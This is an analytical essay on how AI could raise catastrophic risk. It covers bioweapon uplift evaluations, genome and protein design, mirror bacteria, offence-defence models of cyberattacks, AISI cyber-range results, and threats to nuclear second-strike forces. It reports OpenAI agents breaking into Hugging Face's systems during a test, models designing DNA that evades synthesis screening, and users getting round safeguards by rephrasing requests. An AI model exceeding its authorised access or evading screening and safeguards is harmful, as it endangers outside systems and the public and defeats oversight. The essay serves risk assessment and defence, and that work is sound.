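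The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from specialists who tried to develop weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and then scored its help from 0 to 4. Biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. Its plans were too optimistic, and some contained errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught these mistakes, but others carried them forward, much as the beginners did in Hong's trial.

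In a second, less reassuring exercise, Anthropic's partner, Frontier Design Group, paired PhD biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other teams, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had only five teams and the task was defensive, but replacing a rare specialist with a generalist and an AI is close to what CB-2 describes.

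All of these are the developer's own judgments. Anthropic brings in outside experts, but it chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has passed them. A finding that CB-2 had been reached would be expensive for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and that Anthropic accepts its models may provide significant uplift to such people while falling short of the new test. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers AI substituting for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. The worry seems justified, because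 a team that already has an expert could use AI to work faster or try more designs without replacing anyone. AI could therefore already be adding to the danger of new weapons even if CB-2 has not been reached.

### Designing genomes and proteins

Genome language models are relevant as well as chatbots. They learn from DNA sequences in roughly the way chatbots learn from text, and can then write new sequences. Until recently, biologists who designed living things mostly worked on single genes or small groups of them, because a whole genome has many interacting parts and one mutation can stop it from working. King, Driscoll and colleagues used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, *Science*, August 2026). Their September 2025 preprint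 described this as the first generative design of viable phage genomes.

Drug Target Review reports that some of the AI-designed viruses could infect bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural phage. This could help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It also shows that AI can design working viruses that are not found in nature and that can overcome defences their targets have evolved.

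Designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic would be much harder. These phages have some of the simplest genomes known, and they do not infect people. King and colleagues could test their designs on bacteria in a dish, but nobody can measure how a new disease spreads through a human population without releasing it. A designer of human pathogens would have to rely on prediction or poor substitutes. The field is also young. CAS, which indexes scientific literature, counted 88 documents on AI-assisted genome design, of which only eight concerned whole genomes or chromosomes.

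General-purpose models are also improving at designing proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% on a test of designing new proteins to meet a list of requirements, up from 40.4% for Mythos 5. A computer estimates whether these designs would fold properly. On a second test, where the model ranks candidate proteins and the ranking is checked against laboratory results, the score rose only from 48.2% to 49.3%. The gain was smaller on the test that relied on physical experiments, though two tests are too few to establish a pattern.

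### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. The two forms are mirror images that cannot be superimposed, and a molecule's handedness affects what it can interact with, just as a left hand does not fit a right-hand glove (Field 2024, *Scientists urge halt to research on creating synthetic “mirror” bacteria*). Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these components reversed. None exists, and evolution is very unlikely to produce one from ordinary life because every part would have to be reversed at once.

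In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al., *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might get past many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. The group concluded that mirror organisms "should not be created" (*The story of mirror life*, 2025).

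Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium infect anything, so the warning is a prediction based on how immunity works. Many nutrients would also have the wrong handedness for such an organism, which might limit how far it spread. The group reasoned that a mistake could be irreversible, while the world would lose little by not building the organism. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells herself before she changed her mind.

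Some of the signatories, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that the technology is 10 to 30 years away. *The story of mirror life* gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove hard. Adamala told Scientific American that no step relied on a breakthrough that might never happen, and that she could list what remained to be done.

Solving a list of known problems is the kind of work that AI might speed up. If research went ten times faster, 10 to 30 years would become one to three, though the time needed to grow and test cells would probably keep the speedup smaller than that. AI might reduce the number of people required even more than the time. At present, making a mirror cell would take substantial investment and the cooperation of scientists in several specialties, many of whom oppose the project. Their refusal is a barrier that an AI able to do most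 of their work would remove.

AI might also help people prevent this, by testing the warning's assumptions without building the organism or by finding drugs that work regardless of handedness. The episode is a partial exception to Bostrom's view that humanity has relied on luck, because scientists identified a possible "black ball" technology at least a decade before anyone could create it.

### From a pathogen to an existential catastrophe

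To cause an existential catastrophe, someone would have to make a dangerous pathogen, and it would then have to spread faster than the response could contain it and reach nearly everyone, or else leave the survivors unable ever to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has to pass five barriers and has a one in ten chance at each. Its overall chance of success is then one in 100,000. If AI doubled the chance at one barrier, the overall chance would double, and if it did so at all five, the overall chance would rise 32-fold, to about one in 3,000. In practice the barriers are not independent, since someone skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next, but the example shows why researchers cannot determine the size of the risk from a trial of laboratory skills alone.

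The newest barrier is the AI's refusal to help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards. Companies have since added stronger filters, and Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the American broadcaster WDBO. But filters work only where companies switch them on, and the 133 million contractor conversations in The Next Web's headline took place without them.

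A would-be attacker also needs materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Anthropic used a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to see whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that would get past such screening and still function. The model met all the criteria for one of ten target pathogens. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to stop using the test. Screening fails if an attacker can find one supplier that does not screen orders, and comparing orders with known threats works badly against new ones. Suppliers could instead try to predict what a sequence would do, and AI might make that practical.

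Next, the pathogen would have to work. Most novices in Hong's trial could not finish the core tasks even with a stocked laboratory. Experts would do much better with known agents, but they would have the problem of testing a new one. A superintelligence might predict a new organism's behaviour well enough to reduce the uncertainty about whether it would work, and this could be its biggest difference from the models of 2026.

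The response to an outbreak would depend on how soon anyone noticed it. HIV spread among people for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981, whereas Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 within weeks of the first reported cases. Hospitals find outbreaks when they see unusual cases. Routine sequencing of samples from sewage or travellers could find outbreaks earlier, even of diseases nobody has thought to look for, and AI could help pick out the strange sequences.

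Isolation can start before anyone understands the disease. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its borders, and masks and clean air protect against many airborne infections even when nobody knows which one is circulating. But people still have to grow food and keep water and electricity running. If those workers could not do their jobs safely, shortages might kill people who were not infected. Stocks of good protective equipment for them would do a lot to prevent a pandemic from causing society to collapse.

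Testing and manufacturing a vaccine can take longer than designing it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the genome, but regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until late 2020, and manufacturing enough for the world took much longer. AI would therefore save little time by speeding up the design of a similar vaccine. It would save more by improving factories or by predicting which candidates are safe, which might shorten trials. Design could be the slow part for a vaccine against an unfamiliar organism, and AI's help with design would then be worth more.

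Even a disease that defeated all these measures might not end humanity. If it killed 99.99% of people, about 800,000 would remain, some on islands or in other remote places. An infection that needs human hosts also tends to run out of them as the population thins. Extinction is therefore much harder to cause than mass death. It is less clear whether so few scattered survivors could rebuild.

Mirror bacteria might not follow this pattern. If they could live in soil and water, they would not need human hosts, and people who had isolated themselves could not count on the outbreak ending. If they also infected crops, they would threaten the survivors' food supply even in places where nobody was ill.

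## Would attackers gain more from AI than defenders?

Someone who releases an engineered pathogen has to succeed only once, while the people defending against it may have to protect billions. But in software, an AI that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the programmer who would fix it. How much AI adds to the danger therefore depends on how much it helps each side. Scholars of war study this as the offence-defence balance, or how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the technology of the time.

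One way to measure the balance is to compare costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3:1, and an invention that lowers the ratio makes attacks more attractive. Speed matters too, since a vaccine is little use if the disease spreads everywhere before the vaccine is ready. Defence is also harder when it has to work everywhere at once. A national electricity grid has thousands of substations, and an attacker can pick the worst-guarded one. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post on how AI could spread dangerous weapons, knocking out a third of Ukraine's grid in a week required only about a fifth of the attacking drones to get through.

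Making attack easier does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because they must then spend heavily on deterrence and wars are large. If attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. But even a short war would do great damage if it were fought with a weapon that could kill most of humanity.

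### Attack first, defence later

The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more, even if their weapons stay the same. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a wall along a border. Attackers can go round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the defence might have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

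Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many conflicts, increased investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of investment, the attacker benefits because it can concentrate on whatever the defender has left uncovered. Once the defender can cover nearly everything, further investment closes the remaining gaps. This pattern matters here because AI could multiply both sides' efforts very quickly, for example by doing the work of thousands of people who search software for flaws.

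Take a program with 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of each other, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can exploit a flaw only after finding one that the defender missed, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*) for each flaw. The chance that the attacker holds at least one is

$$1-(1-q(1-q))^{100}$$

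| Chance of finding each flaw (*q*) | Average number of flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When the attacker and defender both find few flaws, the attacker has little to exploit, even though the defender has missed almost all the flaws. As both sides improve, the attacker at first has more unfixed flaws to choose from. When both find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already fixed the ones the attacker finds. But the defender is no safer when both sides find 99% of the flaws than when both find 1%, and most of the benefit comes from the last percentage point.

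The result depends on several assumptions, and slow patching is probably the easiest way to overturn it. Suppose both sides find 99.9% of the flaws but users install only 99% of the fixes in time. The attacker's chance of having a usable flaw then rises from 9.5% to 67%. Even a perfect search would only lower it to 63%, because users would still miss 1% of the fixes.

The example also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers constantly write new code, and AI helps them write more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appeared.

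The example may be too pessimistic because it assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Two people searching by hand will often find different flaws, but two people using the same AI may find the same ones, and the defender can fix any flaw that both sides know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this kind of overlap favours the defender. However, an attacker with a better model than anyone else's would still find flaws that the defender missed.

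*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the reassuring long-run result does not protect organisations that don't invest in defence. If a hospital finds half of its security flaws while criminals find 99.9%, the criminals will almost certainly know of one the hospital missed.

However, a single flaw may not be enough, because many attacks have to get through several layers of protection. If each layer independently stops nine attacks in ten, adding one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates that small changes in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders get through, can matter as much as enormous changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow an attack by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often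 move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so AI's speed may help them less than it seems.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports results from two small ranges with no active defenders, where the attacker already had a foothold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10.

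In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Both of these models beat that trend. AISI could not tell whether this marked a lasting acceleration, partly because its longest tasks had become too easy to measure the models properly.

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberate route for an attacker. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months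 on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to hold for much longer. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so money would hardly limit anyone with unrestricted access to the models.

The test still lacked much of what protects a real organisation. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching for intruders. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models easier access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But real systems are vulnerable too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging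 Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's evidence included working attacks that Astra developed against a hardened browser and operating system. AISI's researchers said their later results supported the classification.

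*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Attacking Zero Energy did not require evasion because nobody was on duty there, but on Irregular's evasion tasks Astra scored 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. "Hardened" can describe very different levels of protection, so Irregular's findings need not contradict OpenAI's, but they leave it doubtful that Astra could get into the best-defended systems.

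In both evaluations, Astra found flaws in widely used software that people and earlier models had missed. In terms of the flaw-finding example, searchers are therefore probably far from finding 99% of all flaws, and better AI may favour attackers for some time even if defenders win in the end. But OpenAI and Irregular said they were reporting the flaws to those responsible for the software, so the tests also helped defenders.

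Attackers can become more capable without succeeding more often, because defenders adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which made presidents much easier to shoot. Assassinations did not soar, because bodyguards changed how they worked. Some people are also reassured that deaths from conflict show no long-run trend, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that such deaths do not measure the balance. The death rate could stay steady while spending on protection grows. Defenders also tend to adapt after a failure, such as an assassination or a data theft, and they could not do so after a catastrophe that humanity did not survive.

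### Defences that people can copy and defences they must build

Software defenders have a great advantage because a programmer can write a fix once and send it to a billion devices at almost no cost. But each device still has to install it. A phone can update itself overnight, while the operators of a power station may have to shut down equipment before they can update its control computers. Some old machines no longer get fixes at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC urged organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes the outcome of a contest between AI attackers and AI defenders as uncertain, but predicts that attackers will have the advantage against neglected systems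 on which a lot depends.

Defence against drones is harder to copy. The steering software costs almost nothing to duplicate, but someone has to build the defensive drones and station them near whatever they protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with missile defence, where they expect the attacker to keep gaining as the numbers grow. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, on average one missile in ten gets through. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles produce one hit and a thousand produce 100. Firing many more interceptors would not solve the problem, because they would get in each other's way.

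Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it plausible, though far from certain, that a large enough swarm could seal off the airspace around a target. Protecting a whole population this way would be much harder than protecting a warship, because an attacker could send its drones wherever there were no defending drones.

Copying helps defenders even less in biology. A laboratory can email a vaccine design, but doses, masks and clean air have to reach each person or building. Better AI may not make up for this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable system for predicting proteins might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the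 advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, but the practical difficulties of defence also suggest that attackers have an advantage.

Screening DNA orders is the exception, because suppliers can share the software and blocking an order stops an attack before the whole population needs protection. But screening works only if nearly every supplier takes part.

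### From a cyberattack to a larger catastrophe

A cyberattack is very unlikely to end humanity by itself, because it does not infect people and engineers can restore computers from backups. It could do more harm by starting another disaster or disabling things people need to survive one.

Electricity is the clearest case. Without it, water pumps, fuel stations and refrigerated warehouses stop, and hospitals depend on generators that run out of fuel. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Recovery would take longer if an attack damaged the equipment. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, showed that malicious code can break machines. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace, so damaging many of them at once could leave whole regions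 without power for longer than their food and fuel would last.

Until now, an attack on so many different systems would have needed a large number of skilled people, but AI could do their work. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview successfully attacked an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. That system was small and undefended, so the result is little evidence of how AI would perform against a real grid, but it does show that AI's abilities extend beyond office computers.

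An attack on the financial system could cause shortages even if warehouses were full. If payments failed, shops and fuel suppliers could not trade normally, and wages would stop arriving. Corrupted account records could be worse than an outage, because banks would have to work out which copies to trust before reopening. Banks and governments could probably improvise with cash, rationing and credit if power and communications still worked. During a severe pandemic, they would have to do this with many of their staff ill.

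A digital attack on military command systems could lead to war. Officers who suddenly lost contact with their forces might think an invasion had begun, and an intrusion into the systems that control nuclear weapons would be even more alarming.

A cyberattack might also help someone make a biological weapon. If attackers stole the weights of an advanced AI, the numbers that make up the trained model, they could run it without the company's filters.

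### Putting defence first

If AI helps attackers before it helps defenders, one remedy is to give defenders earlier access. In the earlier example, suppose defenders use a new model to find 99% of the flaws, while attackers with an older model find 10%. The attackers' chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw is then about 9.5%, compared with 63% if both sides find 99%. Once the attackers catch up, the defenders keep their advantage only if they have by then found almost all of the remaining flaws.

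OpenAI attempted something like this with GPT-6 Astra. It released the model broadly in September 2026 but initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme named Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who can keep rephrasing a request may eventually get an answer, though OpenAI also monitors users for abuse. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a commercial reason to extend access.

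Openly released models limit how long such a head start can last. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI did not claim that open models would match closed models' more recent jumps as quickly. A few months might be enough to fix the most important software, but not to refit a country's buildings with better ventilation.

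*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that pushing the balance towards defence is probably more useful than working out which side it favours. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that research meant for defenders can also help attackers. A better tool for finding flaws, for example, can be used by both. Tools that install fixes safely, restore damaged systems or make protective equipment cheaper offer attackers much less, so they are safer to develop first.

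Putting defence first is hard when it means delaying something that a rival might not delay. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on how dangerous haste is. Miles Brundage argues that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as AI improves. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that promises to hold back would be hard to check because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period when states cannot tell how capable their rivals are, and thinks that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Her argument is a reason against a long general slowdown, but a much weaker one against giving defenders access to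 a finished model a few months early.

Countries can do some defensive work without an agreement. Rivals use much of the same software, so a published fix protects all of them, and a government can pay for one without trusting the others. But many governments also keep secret stocks of software flaws for their own attacks. A fix that protects a country's hospitals may make one of those flaws useless to its intelligence agency, so a government that put defence first would lose some of its ability to attack, even if no rival did the same.

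## Could superintelligence destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent?

No country can protect its cities against a large nuclear attack. Nuclear states rely instead on their second-strike capability, which lets them retaliate. An attacker with superintelligence might try to eliminate that capability by finding and destroying the weapons, cutting off the order to fire them, or shooting down any missiles the victim still launches.

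In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the main ways states protect their nuclear weapons. The United States divides its weapons among submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos, so an attacker would have to solve several problems at once. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide.

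A state needs only a few surviving nuclear weapons to be safe from invasion. James Fearon uses North Korea as an example in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear missiles make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflicts since then to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

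Enormous wealth from AI would therefore not be enough to let a country conquer a nuclear rival. For that, the AI would have to make a disarming strike reliable or a defence nearly perfect. Fearon doubts it could do either, and he means his argument to cover superintelligence as well as present-day systems.

### How good would a first strike have to be?

A counterforce strike is an attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. Suppose the enemy has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent chance *p* of destroying each one. On average, 200(1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*<sup>200</sup>.

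| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

A 99% success rate would be extraordinary for a military operation on this scale, but it would still leave an 87% chance that at least one launcher survives. If the survivor is a submarine, it could carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Even a 99.9% success rate leaves an 18% chance of retaliation. Under the simple rule for deterrence, *sL* > (1 − *s*)*G*, an 18% chance is enough to deter any leader who thinks retaliation would be at least five times as bad as a successful strike would be good.

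These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose the whole strike instead relied on one tracking system, with a 99% chance of working perfectly and a 1% chance of failing completely. The average number of survivors would still be two, but there would be a 99% chance that no launchers survived and a 1% chance that all 200 did.

A command network can likewise make the launchers fail together. If the attacker has a 50% chance of breaking the network so badly that no surviving crew can fire, its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 13% to 57%, even though it is no better at hitting launchers. Correlation can also help the target. If there is a one in ten chance that the target has a decoy good enough to save 20 launchers, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 90%, however accurate its missiles are, and the attacker would not know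 the odds of facing such a decoy.

People also disagree about whether a first strike would have to destroy every launcher to be worthwhile. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics believe that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage to the United States would make "winning" nearly meaningless. American policy has long followed the other school, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. For a leader who takes this second view, AI could make a first strike more attractive long before it could prevent all retaliation.

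### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. The oceans cover well over 100 million square miles, and seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals. Searchers mostly have to listen, but currents and temperature layers distort sound, ships add noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

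AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that mean little separately. A moving submarine can leave a slight wake on the surface that satellite radar may detect, and its steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large constellations of radar satellites, and satellites that use laser pulses to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Because the satellites would only glimpse each submarine, underwater drones would have to follow it once it was found.

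Better software would not remove the need for this hardware. Today's underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. An attacker would need enormous numbers of them, including in waters that its rival defends. The target could jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no foreign navy could follow. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick's judgment that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. That forecast is about foreseeable technology, and a superintelligence might find methods that nobody has foreseen.

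The Cold War offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Although the US never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt and left its most secure weapons exposed for years.

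Mobile launchers look easier for AI to find. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a recognition system. Faster analysis would help because a launcher can be anywhere within a circle that grows as it drives. A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 30 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite saw it, but only three kilometres away after three minutes. Cutting the delay to a tenth shrinks the circle's area to a hundredth, so the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it.

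The same geometry helps the target, since doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area. Lalwani lists other cheap countermeasures, including netting over roads, dummy launchers and, in a war, attacks on the satellites themselves. The target doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to use them, but it does need to be prepared. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to find only a few submarines at sea.

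AI could also improve deception. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks it might act as a "fog of war machine" that hides forces more effectively than it finds them. Geist also argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. A problem that is impossible to solve exactly in every case can still allow good guesses in the cases that matter.

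Specialists already disagreed about this in 2017, at workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held for AI and nuclear experts. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that a group of mostly nuclear specialists thought AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI systems that learn to produce convincing fakes, disagreed and expected states to protect their launchers by fooling the AI. Policy officials at a later workshop suggested the simpler approach of attacking the sensors and communications that the AI depended on.

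### Silencing the command network

An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could stop the crews from receiving orders, but that would mean disabling many systems. The American command system includes more than 150, among them satellites, radars, aircraft and underground bunkers. Some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit, and AI does not help warheads penetrate further into the ground.

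A cyberattack is the more likely method. AI models broke into Britain's hardest test network in 2026, but no security staff were defending it. A nuclear command network would be better guarded and at least partly cut off from other computers. Fearon thinks states could isolate these systems much more strictly and back up their encryption with printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons themselves are old, simple technology with no network connection for a hacker to use.

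An attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its plan would work. Practising on the real network might look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network, whose details are closely guarded. If the attacker kept hidden access for years, the other side would have all that time to discover it.

Even a partial success could help the attacker. A few hours of confusion would give it more time to hunt for launchers, so it would no longer have to hit them all at once. Delay matters most for missiles in silos. An attacker knows where these are, but the target can fire them as soon as it detects an attack, a policy called launch on warning. Pimpale calculates that missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning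 and order a response. On those figures, the silos could be destroyed before leaders had decided how to respond.

Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure a response if its leaders were killed. To prevent retaliation, an attacker that killed the leaders would still have to find the submarines and launchers.

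Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could secretly control or blackmail the people in the chain of command. He says an AI with that power would create much larger problems than nuclear ones. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out a superintelligence with that power, so his confidence applies only to one without it.

### Shooting down what is left

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike. In the example of 200 launchers, suppose each carries one missile. If the attacker destroys 99% of the launchers and shoots down 90% of the missiles that survivors fire, each launcher has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a missile through. The attacker's chance of escaping all damage is then 82%, the same as if it had destroyed 99.9% of the launchers. Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes the scheme workable.

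Present missile defences fall far short of stopping a large nuclear attack. An interceptor has to hit an object travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the engagement lasts less than half an hour. By Pimpale's count, the United States has 44 such interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing three at each missile would stop about 91% of them if the misses were independent, but the interceptors would run out after 14 missiles. An enemy can also release decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors and cost much less than interceptors.

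AI might tell decoys from warheads by spotting differences that people miss. But it would need good data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy could spoil that data by staging misleading missile tests. Interceptors in orbit could avoid the problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases warheads or decoys. But because they circle the Earth, most of them are too far away to hit a given missile at any moment. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If that number grows in proportion to the number of missiles, the constellation of about 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale thinks AI could make affordable would stop around 60 such missiles launched together from one place. A full Russian attack would overwhelm it, but it might cope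 with the missiles Russia had left after an effective first strike against it.

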